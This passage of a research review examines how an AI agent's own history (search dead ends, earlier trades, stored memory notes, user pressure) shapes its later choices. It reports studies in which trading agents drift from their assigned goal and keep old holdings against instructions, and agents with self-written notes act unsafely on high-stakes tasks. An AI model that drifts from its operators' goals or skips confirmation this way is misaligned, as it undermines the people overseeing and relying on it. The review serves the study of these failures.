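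Other research suggests that the place of a text in a conversation matters more than what the prompt says about its author. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judged actions more leniently when the actions appeared in the model's own earlier turn, especially if the model had actually produced them. Statements about who had produced the actions made little difference. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Across 14 models without a reasoning phase, the success rate averaged 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply. Tsui points out that this design can't separate the speaker's role from the position of the text, and so limits the claim to conversational role. IBIS can't separate the two either.

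Labels can matter, however. Gemma's tendency to keep an answer it could see disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model.

To settle the question, an experiment would use Xiao and Yu's worlds and vary the format and the label independently. Half the agents would see the record as tool calls, and half would see a summary containing the same queries and results. Within each half, researchers would use one sentence to tell each agent either that it had done this work or that it was taking over another agent's session. Each of the four versions would need both a dead-end and a neutral record, so that researchers could apply the decomposition to each version and compare the second part across them.

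Researchers could also test whether it matters that a model actually wrote the transcript it continues. They could let two models run into dead ends on their own, save the transcripts, and then have each model continue from its own transcript and from the other's. This would compare how the two models continue the same transcript when only one of them wrote it.

| If persistence depends on | Dead-end records should reduce switching most when |
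|---|---|
| what the prompt says about ownership | the label says the work is the agent's own, in either format |
| place and format in the conversation | the record consists of tool calls, whatever the label says |
| having really done the searches | a model continues from its own transcript |
| what the record contains | no version stands out |

Qwen3-Next and GLM-5 would be good models to start with, because dead-end records affected them most. In some of the worlds, the earlier path should also be the right one. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether an agent has become worse at judging leads or is generally more willing to continue. The second group of IBIS cases helps to resolve the same ambiguity.

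### Failing investments

Psychologists usually study escalation of commitment by comparing people who made an earlier decision with people who inherited it. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, people put the most money into a failing division of a company when they had chosen that division themselves. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapted the comparison by labeling a questionable past decision as either the model's own or someone else's.

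In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) asked OpenAI's o4-mini to play a finance executive who gives $10 million to one of two divisions, learns how that division did over the next five years, and then splits another $20 million between the two. In half of the 2,000 runs, a predecessor had made the first investment instead. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

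| Results of the first investment | The model had made it | A predecessor had made it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, the model gave slightly less to a division it had chosen itself, the reverse of what people do. Here too, the content of the history mattered far more than who had made the choices in it. The results of the first investment changed the allocation by more than $9 million, while who had chosen the division changed it by at most about half a million.

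Barkett and colleagues also found escalation in two other set-ups, but neither is good evidence of a sunk-cost effect. In one, two copies of the model discussed a failing investment. They escalated in 99.2% of runs when they decided as equals and 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. However, the reported figures are inconsistent. One division's average share of the money is 0.99 in one group and 0.46 in the other. The groups are almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.49.

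In the other set-up, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division and had a child's college fees to pay, so the role included a financial reason to support the division. The experiment had no version without these pressures for comparison.

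Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested sunk costs more directly, with short stories about failing projects. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B had to decide whether to continue each project, and some versions included a sentence about past investment. Across 12 combinations of story, instructions and personality, that sentence never changed the rate of continuing by more than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people.

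Bose's stories state outright that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. Barkett and colleagues gave o4-mini the results of each division. Search agents, however, have to work out for themselves whether a lead is worth following. This contrast suggests that a record of past work affects models mainly by changing what they expect to find, but it doesn't establish this, because Xiao and Yu tested neither o4-mini nor gpt-oss-120B.

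### Why continuing need not reveal a preference

Suppose a search agent cares only about answering correctly. It thinks the answer is 60% likely to lie along its current route and 40% likely to lie along another, so it continues. An observer who knows that the route is a dead end may wrongly conclude that the agent likes the route, when it is only mistaken about the documents. The observer faces the same problem as with the two diners at Bella Napoli.

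Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments shows that a suggestion can steer a search even when there is no earlier work. A user names a wrong answer, says they aren't sure about it, and asks the agent to check. The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points and reduced the share of runs in which its searches found a document supporting the right answer from 76% to 20.5%. Yet Luna was among the models least affected by dead-end records. Claude Opus 5 resisted wrong suggestions, but dead-end records lowered its rate of switching by 15 points. If beliefs explain both results, models must differ in which sources they trust.

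An agent might also continue because it expects switching to require extra searches. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, the agent gives its present route a 45% chance of success and the alternative a 50% chance, and the extra searches needed to start again subtract 1 in total. Continuing is then worth 4.5 and switching is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent stays on the route it considers less likely to succeed. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the agent had enough calls to start again, since the right route needed four documents and the limit was 12 calls. But the system prompt didn't mention that limit, so an agent could have expected to run out sooner.

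A third explanation is that the model imitates its own transcript. Language models are good at continuing patterns, such as a long series of similar searches. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that as a conversation grew, models attended more and more to their own earlier responses, especially to words at the same position as the one they were writing. Regularly deleting most of the history raised the average score of Qwen3-8B on eight agent tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. On a web-search benchmark, the best version of this method scored 29.3%, compared with 25.0% for keeping only the last six rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. Deleting history removes misleading leads as well as patterns, so the improvement doesn't show that imitation caused the lower scores.

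Mistakes can spread in a similar way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors when their history contained more errors, beyond what the length of the context explained, and that larger models were affected too. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect disappears in Qwen3 models when they think before answering. Tsui reduced the failure to correct errors by 89.3% just by adding the word "Wait" after the error. If one word is enough to make a model correct itself, the model probably wasn't attached to its mistake.

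Imitation of the record's format can't fully explain Xiao and Yu's results, because the neutral history had the same format as the dead-end one and eight of the nine models still switched every time after it. If those eight models are imitating the record, they must be continuing the topic of its searches. The request after the record, which was to continue the investigation "from where you left off", may have encouraged this. An obedient agent could take that as an instruction to stay on the same route, but after ten unrelated searches it would have no particular route to stay on.

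Researchers could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could add a reliable note that the present route doesn't lead to the answer, which should make the agent switch if it stayed because it believed otherwise. They could tell the agent that it has plenty of calls left, in case it stayed because it expected to run out after switching. To test for imitation, they could replace the tool calls with a summary of the same facts, and to test for obedience, they could ask the agent simply to answer the question.

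A preference for the path would be more plausible if the agent still continued after all these changes, especially if it gave up some chance of a correct answer to do so. Even then, it might be following a fixed rule to continue, and we can't tell such a rule from a preference by looking at choices alone if we don't know how the agent decides. The note about the route would be the easiest change to try first, because the program that generates Xiao and Yu's worlds already labels the documents that belong to the dead end.

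## Trading agents that keep pursuing an earlier goal

Agents on long jobs may have to change goals partway through, and some keep working towards the old one. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) used a simulated hedge fund to measure what they call "goal drift", an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal.

### Profit first, emissions later

In the simulation, a language model manages a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Each step is one quarter. The agent gets a budget, news and growth forecasts for a few stocks, and it can trade stocks or look up a company's emissions. Stocks of high-emission companies grow much faster than the others, so the agent can't pursue high profits and low emissions at once.

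The agent is instructed to pursue low emissions, but first it must maximise returns until the firm manages $5 billion. It must then switch immediately, spend its whole budget on reducing emissions, and sell the stocks with comparatively high emissions. Nobody announces the switch, so the agent has to keep checking the firm's size. The researchers fixed in advance when the firm would reach $5 billion. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, and the longest version averaged about 91,000 tokens. The researchers then observed the agent for ten more steps.

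They made sure each agent ended the profit phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in high-emission stocks. They then ran 20 continuations of each recorded profit phase and compared these runs with a baseline in which the same model had the emissions goal from the start and no earlier holdings.

- Action drift is the share of available money that went into low-emission stocks in the baseline, minus the same share after a profit phase. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.
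- Inaction drift is the share of the final portfolio in high-emission stocks after a profit phase, minus the same share in the baseline.

Negative scores count as zero, so random variation alone can push the averages slightly above zero.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no action drift in any of its 240 runs, and kept a few old stocks only in the hardest conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought almost only the right stocks, except when it was under pressure from emails and news articles to return to pursuing profit, but it kept more of the old stocks as the profit phase got longer. GPT-4o drifted more than Haiku on both measures after the two longest profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

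### Newer models that take over an older model's work

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with five newer models. The first test was simpler. The agent's goal was profit throughout, but it received emails and articles urging it to care about the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted from that goal, while the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

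The researchers then had the newer models continue one of GPT-4o mini's drifting runs for ten steps. Qwen3-235B mostly kept drifting, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

Changing goals was harder still. This time the agent had to minimise emissions first and maximise profit afterwards. The newer models took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after the change was due. When the emissions phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably got rid of all drift within ten steps. Most of the others named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks already in the portfolio.

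In another experiment, each model continued its own work. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions without telling it. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with reasoning usually switched. In one run, it concluded that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate", although its earlier trades had followed the instructions it had at the time.

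The results also depend on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent sorts an emergency-room queue. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift there, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

### What the later trades would suggest

Arike and colleagues published a transcript from the phase in which an agent should have been minimising emissions. By then the agent held about $348 million of high-emission stocks and $279 million of low-emission ones. It tried to buy about $5.3 million of each of two renewable-energy stocks and two oil stocks, but the oil stocks weren't for sale that quarter, so only the renewable purchases went through.

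An observer who saw only the completed purchases would infer that the agent wanted low emissions. The portfolio and the failed orders would suggest that it also cared about profit. A utility function that gives weight to both goals could rationalise the portfolio and the purchases, but the agent's instructions were to ignore profit. For an agent that drifted further, such as GPT-4o mini, the observer might conclude that profit was the only goal.

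Another test shows why that conclusion would be wrong about the model in general. At the end of the profit phase, the researchers cleared the agent's context but kept its portfolio and instructions. Drift then did not increase significantly with the length of the profit phase. The later trades therefore depended on the text of the earlier ones, and a model that seems to prefer oil stocks late in a run may sell them if it starts with an empty context and the same portfolio.

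### Imitation and its rivals

Arike and colleagues think that agents drift mainly because they imitate patterns in a long context. To test this, they replaced everything the agent had written in the profit phase with a meaningless sentence, repeated at each step. Drift increased with the number of these replies. But an agent that copies the meaningless sentence can't call the trading tools, and this counts as maximum drift. The test therefore shows that models imitate the form of their earlier replies, but it doesn't show that they adopt the goal behind them. Models that drifted more in this test also tended to drift more in the original experiment, though most of these correlations weren't statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

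Forgetting the instructions is a less likely explanation for the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, keeping the same amount of text between the instructions and the later choices, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. Models could also recall the instructions without following them. After 64 steps and some pressure from stakeholders, Haiku described both phases correctly, then wrote that it was now choosing stocks purely for growth. However, agents on longer jobs can lose their instructions altogether. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, warns that context-compression software can silently erase parts of an agent's context.

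The old holdings don't explain the drift by themselves either. When the agent kept the portfolio but not the conversation, drift didn't grow with the length of the profit phase. The agent also had no financial switching cost to avoid, since its instructions said the forecasts already accounted for trading fees. But agents may be unsure whether they are supposed to sell. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, Qwen3 called two old stocks "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had no explicit orders to sell. Stating in the prompt that the budget included existing investments made GPT-5-mini consistently follow its goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but made little difference to most other models.

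Models may also drift more easily towards goals they already favour. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but resisted pressure to give up those values. This could help explain why Arike and colleagues' agents, when given only a plain statement of their goal, drifted further from profit towards low emissions than the other way round. However, the emails and articles differed between the two directions, and one set may have been more persuasive. A preference for low emissions can't explain the main experiment, in which agents drifted towards profit.

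The history may also change what an agent believes its employer wants. In the simulations with stakeholder pressure, agents that drifted received news articles praising their new strategy. A model that takes over such a run sees that the firm abandoned its stated goal and did well, so it might reasonably suspect that the instructions are out of date. To distinguish this explanation from imitation, researchers could keep the old trades in the record but remove the praise, or add a message from management confirming the original goal. If the agent still drifted after management clearly confirmed the goal, imitation would be a better explanation.

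### Notes that outlast the conversation

Starting a new conversation removes the old transcript, but many agents keep notes between sessions. According to *PersistBench* (2026), many deployed assistants insert all their stored notes into the prompt of each new session. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, keeps daily logs and a file of long-term facts, preferences and decisions.

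Notes that an agent writes to itself can change its later choices. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents did minor coding jobs, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. In later simulated tasks with much higher stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were more likely to act unsafely if they had such notes. In all eight comparisons, the notes had a larger effect than the full transcripts of the same sessions. The agent may only be mistaken about when the user wants it to ask, but an observer of the later tasks might conclude that it doesn't care about safety.

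Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five assistants usually turned a passing remark into a lasting note about the user. The researchers compared later answers with those given after the same chat without the remark. Only DeepSeek clearly left out more of the important information because of the remark. Gemini left out more after an earlier chat than with no earlier chat, even when that chat didn't contain the remark, so using no earlier chat as the baseline would have exaggerated the remark's effect.

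A note also has no effect if the model never sees it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether assistants followed users' stated preferences about how to interact with them. Assistants without memory chose correctly 49.6% of the time, and those that kept notes in files did so 59.2% of the time. Assistants that searched past sessions for relevant passages scored about 50%, because they retrieved events from those sessions but rarely the users' preferences.

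Researchers often write the agents' memories themselves, which can change the result. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents out-of-date experience of a task. They succeeded 46% of the time when they had done the earlier task themselves, and 88% when the researchers had written a record of it that included checking the result. Without that check in the record, the success rate was 58%. The agents copied the check when the record included it, and this accounted for 30 of the 42 points between that record and their own experience.

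All the evidence on trading agents comes from simulations, and there is little evidence from other agents in everyday use. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent and found that wording strongly affected what they stored. OpenClaw saved a user's claim in 77% of runs when it was phrased as a procedure, but in only 7% when it was phrased as a personal opinion. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) placed thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a live social network. To prevent drift, the researchers stopped the agents from editing their own personality files, so the study can't show how such edits would have changed the agents.

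### Swapping or erasing the memory

In the clearest replacement experiment, *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) paused two robot-control systems partway through a task and replaced their memories, keeping everything else the same. The systems succeeded in 95 of 96 runs when they got their own memories back, but went for the opposite target in all 96 when they got memories from a run with that target.

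Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a partial reversal with a language model. The model began with a description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam changed this to a concise and decisive character and let the model store memories of users who wanted quick, confident answers. Another model then rated how decisive its responses were to five difficult business situations, such as a suspicious payment. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, it fell only to 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

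(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This experiment was small and used only one model. In a follow-up with two other models and unrelated memories, the responses also stayed different after the original description returned. But any extra text in the prompt can change a response, and neither experiment tested restoring the description and clearing the memories together. Tallam points out that doing both would give the model exactly the same input as at the start, so its behaviour would have to return to normal apart from random variation. That wouldn't hold for a trading agent, because it would still have its portfolio.

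### Behaviour on the way back

The incomplete return in Tallam's experiment is an example of hysteresis, which means that a system behaves differently under the same conditions depending on whether it is on the way out or on the way back. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, built an agent that has this property by design. A separate program keeps a number for the agent's mood and includes it in the prompt at every turn. In the versions with inertia, the program updates the mood like this:

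new change = μ × last change + (1 − μ) × (signal − mood)

new mood = mood + new change

The signal measures how positive the latest exchange was, and μ sets the inertia. Suppose μ is 0.8, the mood starts at 0, and the signal is −1 for three hostile turns and then 0 for neutral ones. The mood falls to −0.20, −0.52 and −0.87 over the hostile turns, then to −0.98 after the first neutral turn. A neutral turn before the hostile ones would have left the mood at 0.

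Subaharan ran a 25-turn conversation that became hostile at turn 6 and friendly again at turn 14, and measured hysteresis as the area between the mood's paths down and back up. The area was 0 with no stored mood, 4.36 with simple persistence (μ = 0), 6.85 with inertia of μ = 0.8, and 21.19 with μ = 0.95, where the mood never became positive again before the conversation ended. Subaharan built this inertia in, and the design also guarantees the zero, so the results illustrate hysteresis but don't show that language models have inertia of their own. The area is a rough measure because it compares the two paths over time and not at equal values of the signal.

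Language models can show hysteresis that nobody designed. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a user repeatedly press small open-weight models to accept a wrong answer to a factual question, then withdraw the pressure. Shnaidman measured hysteresis as the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer afterwards, minus its probability in a conversation without pressure. The study tested seven models on two sets of questions and counted how many of the 14 combinations of model and question set returned almost to normal.

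| What happened after the pressure | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore it | 2 of 14 |
| The user admitted the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| The model checked its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| The conversation was deleted | 14 of 14 |

Neutral conversations of similar length left no such bias. In five combinations with strong hysteresis, removing only the most insistent message reduced the average gap from 0.46 to 0.41, and the gap disappeared only when all the pressuring messages were removed. With the whole conversation still in view, adding reliable evidence for the right answer raised the models' average accuracy from 37% to 93%. The pressure therefore had a lasting effect on what the models took to be true, but there is no sign that it gave them a new preference. Shnaidman notes that the models'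 own earlier answers were also in the conversation, so part of the effect may come from a tendency to stay consistent with them.

A similar test for trading agents would gradually increase the number of emails demanding profit, then reduce it, and compare the trades made at each level as the pressure rises and as it falls. Researchers could reset the portfolio at the peak in half the runs and replace the conversation with a neutral summary in half of each group. They could then measure separately how much the old holdings and the earlier conversation keep the agent from returning to its original goal.
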